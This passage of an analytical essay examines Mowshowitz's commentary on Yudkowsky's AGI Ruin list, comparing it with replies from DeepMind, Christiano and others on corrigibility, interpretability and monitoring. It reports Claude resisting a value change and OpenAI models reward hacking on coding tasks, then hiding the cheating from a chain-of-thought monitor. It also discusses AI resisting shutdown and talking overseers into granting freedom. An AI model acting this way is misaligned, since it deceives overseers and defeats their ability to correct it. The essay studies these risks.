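Of the technical problems, Mowshowitz was most hopeful about corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown. But he wrote that more than 99% of people need to hear that corrigibility is unnatural and "stupidly hard", and he addressed his more hopeful comments to the rest.

He observed that some people are already corrigible in a way, because they care more about keeping a decision procedure working than about whether it goes against them. One example is a minister who campaigns to keep her job, leaves office when she loses, and wants her successors to do the same. He also suggested that such a person has a reason not to rig the outcome in either direction, since only an honest decision to remove her is evidence that she should go.

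The second idea is weaker than the first. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that shutting it down would be right, and that its operators are three times as likely to press the button if it is right as if it is wrong. When they press it, the AI's estimate rises only to 25%, so it still thinks they are probably mistaken. The more confident it is in its own judgment, the less a button press changes its mind. Caring about the procedure for its own sake doesn't have this flaw, but Mowshowitz admitted that it has limits in people, who tend to abandon the procedure when following it would mean death or disaster. He cited the old question of whether a constitution is a suicide pact. For an AI with large ambitions, nearly every shutdown would be that kind of case. Ministers who leave office also usually lack the power to stay, while Yudkowsky's problem concerns an AI that has the power to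 resist shutdown.

According to *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, the word "corrigibility" was coined for an AI that lets its creator change its preferences. That is more demanding than what the minister accepts, which is the loss of her post. She would hardly let the winners rewrite her convictions. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses an experiment in which Claude resisted an attempt to change its values, and points out that alignment researchers had warned of this for almost a decade.

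The other route in #24 is CEV, the attempt to give an AI humanity's idealised goals. Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could get it right at the first attempt, and predicted that even a successful attempt would have zero expected value. He didn't explain why, and if he is right, this only removes one of the things worth hoping for.

His later writing offers part of a reason. In January 2026 he wrote three posts on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. In the last, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he warned that people can't set an AI with good values free and expect to do well as a result. He said that ethics doesn't work that way and that anyone who expects it to is "asking for too much."

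The constitution deliberately combines the two routes that Yudkowsky warned people not to confuse. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and to accept human oversight until people can verify that its values deserve trust. Mowshowitz thought that no AI can always do both what people say and what is right, but that it can follow one and give the other a veto. Claude may decline to help with something it finds wrong, but it may not act to stop people from correcting it. He said that reading the document made the relation between corrigibility and real agency seem much less mysterious to him, and that the relation depends on this difference between acting and refusing to act.

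He was "not especially worried about corrigibility now", but he was still uneasy about the future. Anthropic plans to give its models more freedom as trust grows, and he expected that an AI that didn't deserve the freedom would be able to talk people into granting it. He considered the constitution the best approach anyone had, but did not think it would be enough on its own for a sufficiently advanced Claude. So he has kept his 2022 optimism about present systems, but #23 was not about those systems.

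### Looking inside

Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to give a system a particular inner property or confirm that it is there (#17), or what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" (#25). He also says that whatever is there is alien "on a staggering scale" (#33). Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but a conversation with Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had given him some hope. When researchers looked inside some networks, they found that many individual neurons had a recognizable meaning. One might respond to curves in an image, for instance. Mowshowitz also noticed a tension between two of Yudkowsky's claims. If general intelligence has a simple core (#22), then people and machines that share it may be less alien to each other than Yudkowsky says (#33).

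He then wondered whether developers could train on what they observe, selecting for networks with the inner features they want, but immediately saw that the AI might learn to defeat the observation. Yudkowsky makes the same point in #27, to which Mowshowitz replied "Yes, obviously". If you penalise an AI whenever a detector finds a bad thought, you get fewer bad thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

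In 2025 OpenAI tested this on models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers could read this reasoning, a possibility #25 did not cover, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the hope that systems which work through human language would be easier to understand than other AI. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reports that a second model could catch a model cheating on coding tasks by reading its chain of thought. When the researchers penalised the thoughts that gave the cheating away, the agent at first improved without cheating more. With further training it went back to cheating and wrote harmless-looking reasoning that the monitor passed. Part of the evidence came from a toy task with an obvious loophole, which let the researchers count the cheating that the monitor missed.

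In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz turned his old worry into a rule that developers may train on an AI's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tool they use to inspect that method. He said he had already assumed roughly this result and was more surprised that OpenAI had drawn the right lesson. He thought a monitor that kept changing would fail in the same way, though OpenAI's experiment didn't show that. He also thought the rule was hard to follow, because a developer who only fixes the loopholes the monitor finds is already favouring models whose cheating it misses. Even without that pressure, a capable model may hide its reasoning once it works out that people are reading it.

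Later research has given less support to the hope about neurons. *The Story So Far*, also on Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers tried to match patterns across many neurons to many concepts. Different teams mapped the same AI and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no connection to religion. Lie detectors built on these maps generally did no better than simpler methods, and researchers gave up on finding one technique that would explain everything. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still says that people design an AI's training process and not the capabilities that result, and #17 makes the same point about goals.

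Anthropic agrees with Mowshowitz about how alien the machines are. It expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because Claude is trained on so much human text. This is a developer's expectation, however, and Yudkowsky argued in #32 that human words reveal only the surface of human thought.

Researchers in 2026 can use interpretability to answer some narrow questions. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. But researchers have no tool that can reliably answer the question in #25, "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

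## Line-by-line commentary as a way to answer a long argument

Mowshowitz put his own conclusions first, then followed Yudkowsky's order. For each item he quoted the main claim, often shortened, and usually gave a verdict and some reasons. His answer to #8 is two words long, while his answer to #37, on bright-eyed youngsters and cynical veterans, is well over a thousand.

### Forty-three verdicts

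Mowshowitz never added up his verdicts, so the tally below required some judgment calls. A plain yes means he added nothing that limits the claim. A yes with reservations means he broadly accepted the main statement but questioned or qualified some of it. A doubt means the main statement itself did not convince him.

| Verdict | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain yes | 17 | #1, #2, #3, #5, #6, #8, #10, #12, #15, #16, #18, #27, #31, #34, #35, #36, #38 |
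| Yes, with reservations | 17 | #9, #13, #14, #19, #21, #23, #24, #25, #26, #28, #29, #32, #33, #37, #40, #41, #42 |
| Doubt | 8 | #4, #7, #11, #17, #20, #22, #30, #39 |
| No clear verdict | 1 | #43 |

A few of these points could be classified differently. Mowshowitz answered #22 with "Probably", but it is listed here as a doubt because he wrote in his summary that he was not yet convinced general intelligence has a simple core. He doesn't clearly agree or disagree with #14 or #40.

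Mowshowitz's agreement is also uneven. He gave a plain yes to nine of the 12 items in Sections A and B.4, which cover the strategic situation and a few schemes for containing AIs, but to only four of the 18 in B.2 and B.3, which cover training and interpretability. Most of his hesitation was about the technical core, which a summary saying he "mostly agreed" would leave out.

The main strength of line-by-line commentary is that it responds to every point. Someone who replies to a long argument with an essay can skip the points they have no answer to, and readers may not notice. Mowshowitz had to write something under every heading, so his commentary records his agreement as well as his objections, and anyone who wants to dispute his view of #20 can easily find it.

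The totals can mislead, though, because the list repeats itself and a line-by-line commentary has to repeat itself too. Three of Mowshowitz's eight doubts (#7, #11 and #30) are the same doubt, about whether a pivotal weak act exists. His reply to #12, "Yes, yes, we said that already", also counts as a separate agreement.

The layout also hides how the items depend on one another. Mowshowitz agreed with #5, that nobody can build a weak system and declare victory, and then doubted #7, that no pivotal weak act exists. But if people could carry out a pivotal act with help from a weak and safe AI, building the weak system might be enough. He could reconcile the two answers by saying that people would do the dangerous thinking themselves, as he hints at #9. He did notice some other links. At #26, for example, he pointed out that part of the claim holds only if the two-year deadline in #4 does.

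Mowshowitz also leaves out some of his reasons. He answered #8 with "Yes, obviously" and didn't explain why he agreed. In a few places he left the reasons out on purpose. For example, he split off part of #10 as a separate claim, 10a, that an AGI much smarter than people could get them to do what it wants just by having them read its text. He said he was very confident of this and that it seemed unwise to explain why. He may have been right not to explain, but that leaves readers with only his confidence to go on.

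Readers on LessWrong supplied some of the missing reasoning. Mowshowitz had accepted #34, that superintelligences would make deals with one another and leave people out, but remarked that the item would persuade nobody who wasn't already persuaded. A reader asked what had convinced him. Another commenter offered several scenarios. In one, AGIs promise not to use a devastating new weapon on any agent that can inspect their code and has verifiably made the same promise. People can't inspect the code or make a verifiable promise, so they aren't protected.

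Readers also challenged M7, the claim that safety work had done net harm. One argued that if a capabilities researcher moves into useless safety work, progress towards AGI should slow down, unless that work somehow advances capabilities faster than deliberate capabilities work does. Mowshowitz doesn't address this in his reply.

### Ten claims, and the case for ranting

Reducing the list to M1 to M10 offsets some of the drawbacks of line-by-line commentary. Mowshowitz thought all 43 items came from a single consistent picture of the situation, which he was trying to reconstruct. M2 combines the three items on pivotal weak acts. The reduction also makes clear that he found M3 the least convincing claim, and it states M7, which would otherwise have gone unstated. A later LessWrong reviewer, who had gone back and forth between the two posts several times, thought Mowshowitz had captured the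 core points very well.

Mowshowitz fully agreed with M5, which says that the usual safety ideas all fail for the reasons in the list. One of those reasons is #20, on human raters, but he thought an AI with only this flaw would probably be good enough. The positions are compatible, since an idea can fail for other reasons, but a reader couldn't infer his view of #20 from his grade for M5. He also didn't say which of M1 to M9 the conclusion could survive without.

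Mowshowitz wanted someone else to write a second version of the list, properly organised and without the ranting. But he defended the ranting in the original because "the rants contain data" about how Yudkowsky sees the state of the field. Mowshowitz thought a calmer post would have been misleading. He also treated the post's form as evidence of how badly the world had failed to face the problem.

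The first half of this is reasonable, but the second works only for readers who already trust Yudkowsky's judgment, because people also rant when they are wrong, as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out. But a rant does draw attention. The person who posted *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky* to the Effective Altruism Forum preferred the calmer reply by Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, but noticed that it lacked Yudkowsky's "rhetorical oomph".

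*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* comes close to the second version that Mowshowitz requested. It offers ten points and explains that Yudkowsky's list is relatively long and emphasizes specific open technical problems over "the basics". The first point is that AGI able to do science and engineering would probably far outperform people immediately or very soon. It notes that human brains can do astrophysics although evolution never selected them for it. Mowshowitz assumes in his ten claims that someone can build a powerful AGI and starts with what happens if it is unsafe, so a newcomer would need to read the other post first.

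### Agreeing with a claim and worrying about it

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with every item and published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They agreed most with nine items (#1, #2, #8, #14, #16, #18, #23, #28 and #36) and disagreed most with four (#6, #24, #39 and #42). They were divided on another 16.

Mowshowitz doubted none of the nine, and he gave six of them a plain yes. Of the eight items he did doubt, five (#4, #7, #17, #22 and #30) divided the team, and the team mostly rejected a sixth, #39. He was an outsider who feared making stupid errors, but he identified the disputed items rather well. The overlap doesn't show that his doubts were correct, and eight people from one company are a small sample.

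The exception is #6, the claim that someone must carry out a pivotal act. Mowshowitz wrote "Yes" and said he would have put it earlier. The team accepted that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but rejected the assumption that a small group would end it with a single unilateral action. Some respondents thought people could end it through cooperation and regulation, perhaps with help from limited AI systems.

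The DeepMind researchers also found a flaw in their polling method that applies equally to the reply. People often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it. Many of these answers ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree", which tells the reader very little. The researchers concluded that they should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications for risk. In a later comment, the person who ran the poll still hoped someone would try this, and noted that no other group seemed to have run the poll.

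For *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, Lawsen (2022) wrote down reactions while reading, edited them as little as possible, and then borrowed the DeepMind layout. Lawsen isn't an alignment researcher either, and skipped Section C. The post's most useful feature is the abbreviation AFLC ("above 50, lower confidence"), which marks claims that Lawsen thought more likely true than false but held less firmly than Yudkowsky. Lawsen complained that people who argue for such claims usually offer reasons to be above 50%, which doesn't help someone who is already above 50% and wants to know why the figure should be near 100%.

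That distinction matters a good deal for a long argument. Suppose a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true, and a reader gives each one 70%. The reader would answer "yes, probably" five times but should put only about 17% on all five being true. A reader who is 99% sure of each claim should be about 95% sure of all five, yet a column of yeses would look the same for both readers. These figures aren't estimates for Yudkowsky's list, because its claims aren't independent and its conclusion doesn't need all of them.

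Lawsen also raised a point about #26 that Mowshowitz missed. Yudkowsky had said that if a laboratory found its system was planning to kill everyone, it would learn only which system not to run. Mowshowitz broadly agreed. Lawsen called it the worst item up to that point, because proof of such a plan might make it possible to coordinate a halt to capabilities research. One of the DeepMind respondents likewise expected such a discovery to transform the debate among governments and laboratories. This bears directly on #4, the item Mowshowitz doubted most, but he did not make the connection when answering #26.

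### The doubts he shared with Christiano

Christiano published a response, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, later in June 2022. He listed his agreements and disagreements separately, in his own words and order. He agreed on substantial points, including that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there might be no clear warning beforehand. Because he restated these claims instead of just marking agreement with Yudkowsky's sentences, readers can tell what he believed. However, he gave few arguments for his disagreements, so a lack of reasons isn't unique to line-by-line commentary.

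Christiano and Mowshowitz both doubted that only a powerful AGI could end the danger, and that surviving worlds have the kind of plan described in #42. Both thought that people can often check work they could never have produced. They reached the same conclusion about #41 for different reasons. Mowshowitz said that few people in the field write well enough to have produced the list, while Christiano pointed out that a report by his own organisation already described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity.

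Christiano and Mowshowitz questioned many of the same items, but they disagreed about what people can learn before the first critical try, which was the part of the argument Christiano most wanted to dispute. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky moves from "you have to get alignment right on the first critical try" to the much stronger claim that earlier experiments and failures teach you nothing about alignment. He expected AI to improve gradually and to help with alignment research along the way. Mowshowitz fully agreed with M4 and M9, the claims that methods proven on weak systems will fail on powerful ones and that survivable attempts don't tell you whether your solution works.

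*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of 2022, traces the many disagreements to three underlying ones about how fast AI will take off, whether developers can align systems built with roughly today's methods, and what sort of argument should count. If that is right, counting disputed items exaggerates how much there is to settle, because somebody who changed their mind about take-off speed would have to revise many answers at once.

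### Grading the list four years later

The LessWrong user lc went through the items again in April 2026, in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. lc thought that nobody had directly answered or reappraised the list since 2022, although Noosphere89 had done so in September 2024 in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*. lc still agreed with most of the items and marked many with only a tick, which is even less informative than "Yes, obviously". But lc also asked what each claim implies about the models that now exist, and ended with a much lower opinion of the list.

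In #8, Yudkowsky claims that methods that solve problems we want solved readily carry over to ones we don't, much as a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Mowshowitz wrote "Yes, obviously", Lawsen wrote "Yep", and the DeepMind team put it among the items they agreed with most. lc, however, judged that it had "just turned out to be wrong" in the way that matters. Developers spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and a model improves much faster at those skills than at others. lc concluded that developers could therefore train models for safety tasks, such as spotting when another model cheats.

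Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that developers can push one skill only a little ahead of the rest, and that models improve most at tasks whose answers are easy to check, which include software engineering but not conceptual work on alignment. If he is right, #8 could be too strong as written without the outlook being any better, because the skills that developers can train selectively are mostly not the ones alignment needs. This dispute does not appear in the 2022 replies, where everyone had agreed.

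lc also rejected the claim in #30 that an AI whose plans people can fully understand must be weaker than they are. Current models were much better than lc at finding security flaws, yet lc could follow practically everything they did if they explained it. This is a better counterexample than a mathematical proof, since computer security is at least a practical field. It is still some distance from a pivotal act, and a commenter replied that understanding a design for nanotechnology could take people months or years that they might not have.

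lc's larger complaint was that the list relies mostly on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution", which leave it unclear when any of the predicted failures should appear. Christiano, by contrast, had predicted in 2022 that AI would do impressive technical projects by training on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining those abilities. lc thought this described the models of 2026 very well. Yudkowsky often says that one can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. lc answered that some of the people who had best predicted AI's path also disagreed with Yudkowsky about where it would end up.

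That is a fair reason to trust Christiano more, though it isn't evidence about the landing itself. lc noted that the sudden jump in capabilities predicted in #15 had not arrived, and expected gradual progress to continue. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed makes this look a little less secure. Gradual progress can also produce sudden danger, which a commenter compared to the output of a ReLU. If the input starts at −50 and rises by one each month, the danger stays at zero for fifty months, during which every safety test would go well, and then begins to climb even though the rate of progress hasn't changed.

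### Answering on the author's terms

Going through a text in order also means accepting its author's choice of questions. Mowshowitz could agree or disagree that someone must perform a pivotal act, but either way he would be treating "pivotal act" as a sensible category. lc thought the term misled readers into overestimating how powerful an AI must be before it can help at all.

Line-by-line commentary is especially hard for a critic who rejects the list's overall picture. Supporters of shard theory, for instance, hold that rewards build up many separate values in a learning mind, each tied to what it was thinking about when the reward came. On their account, evolution's failure to make people want descendants is weak evidence of what training would do to an AI. This disagreement affects many items on the list, so a critic answering them one by one must either explain the theory repeatedly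 or give answers that make no sense without it.

A recent poll shows how a fixed set of claims can hide an objection of this kind. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026) asked whether robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Michael Dickens called this "the wrong question", because he expected any approach that worked to look completely different from current training. One of the organisers replied that they had worded the claim so that people who think a new paradigm is needed could disagree with it. Anyone reading only the scores would group him with people who think today's methods are enough if developers apply them after pretraining.

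Line-by-line commentary doesn't confine a commentator to the author's frame. The DeepMind respondents attacked the idea of a pivotal act in a survey that took its items from the list, and at #42 Mowshowitz accused Yudkowsky of assuming a kind of plan whose possibility was in question. Noosphere89 quoted and answered the list while arguing, contrary to #21, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Anyone proposing a rival theory also has to address the original claims eventually, and working through them is a good way to find out whether the theory can deal with them. But nothing in the format prompts a commentator to ask whether a question is worth answering, so that depends on the commentator.

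Mowshowitz has used other forms when he wasn't answering a list. In *Attempted Gears Analysis* (2021), he tried to break down an earlier discussion with Yudkowsky into the separate beliefs behind it. *The Crux List* (2023) collects questions whose answers might change people's views of AI risk, regardless of who asked them.
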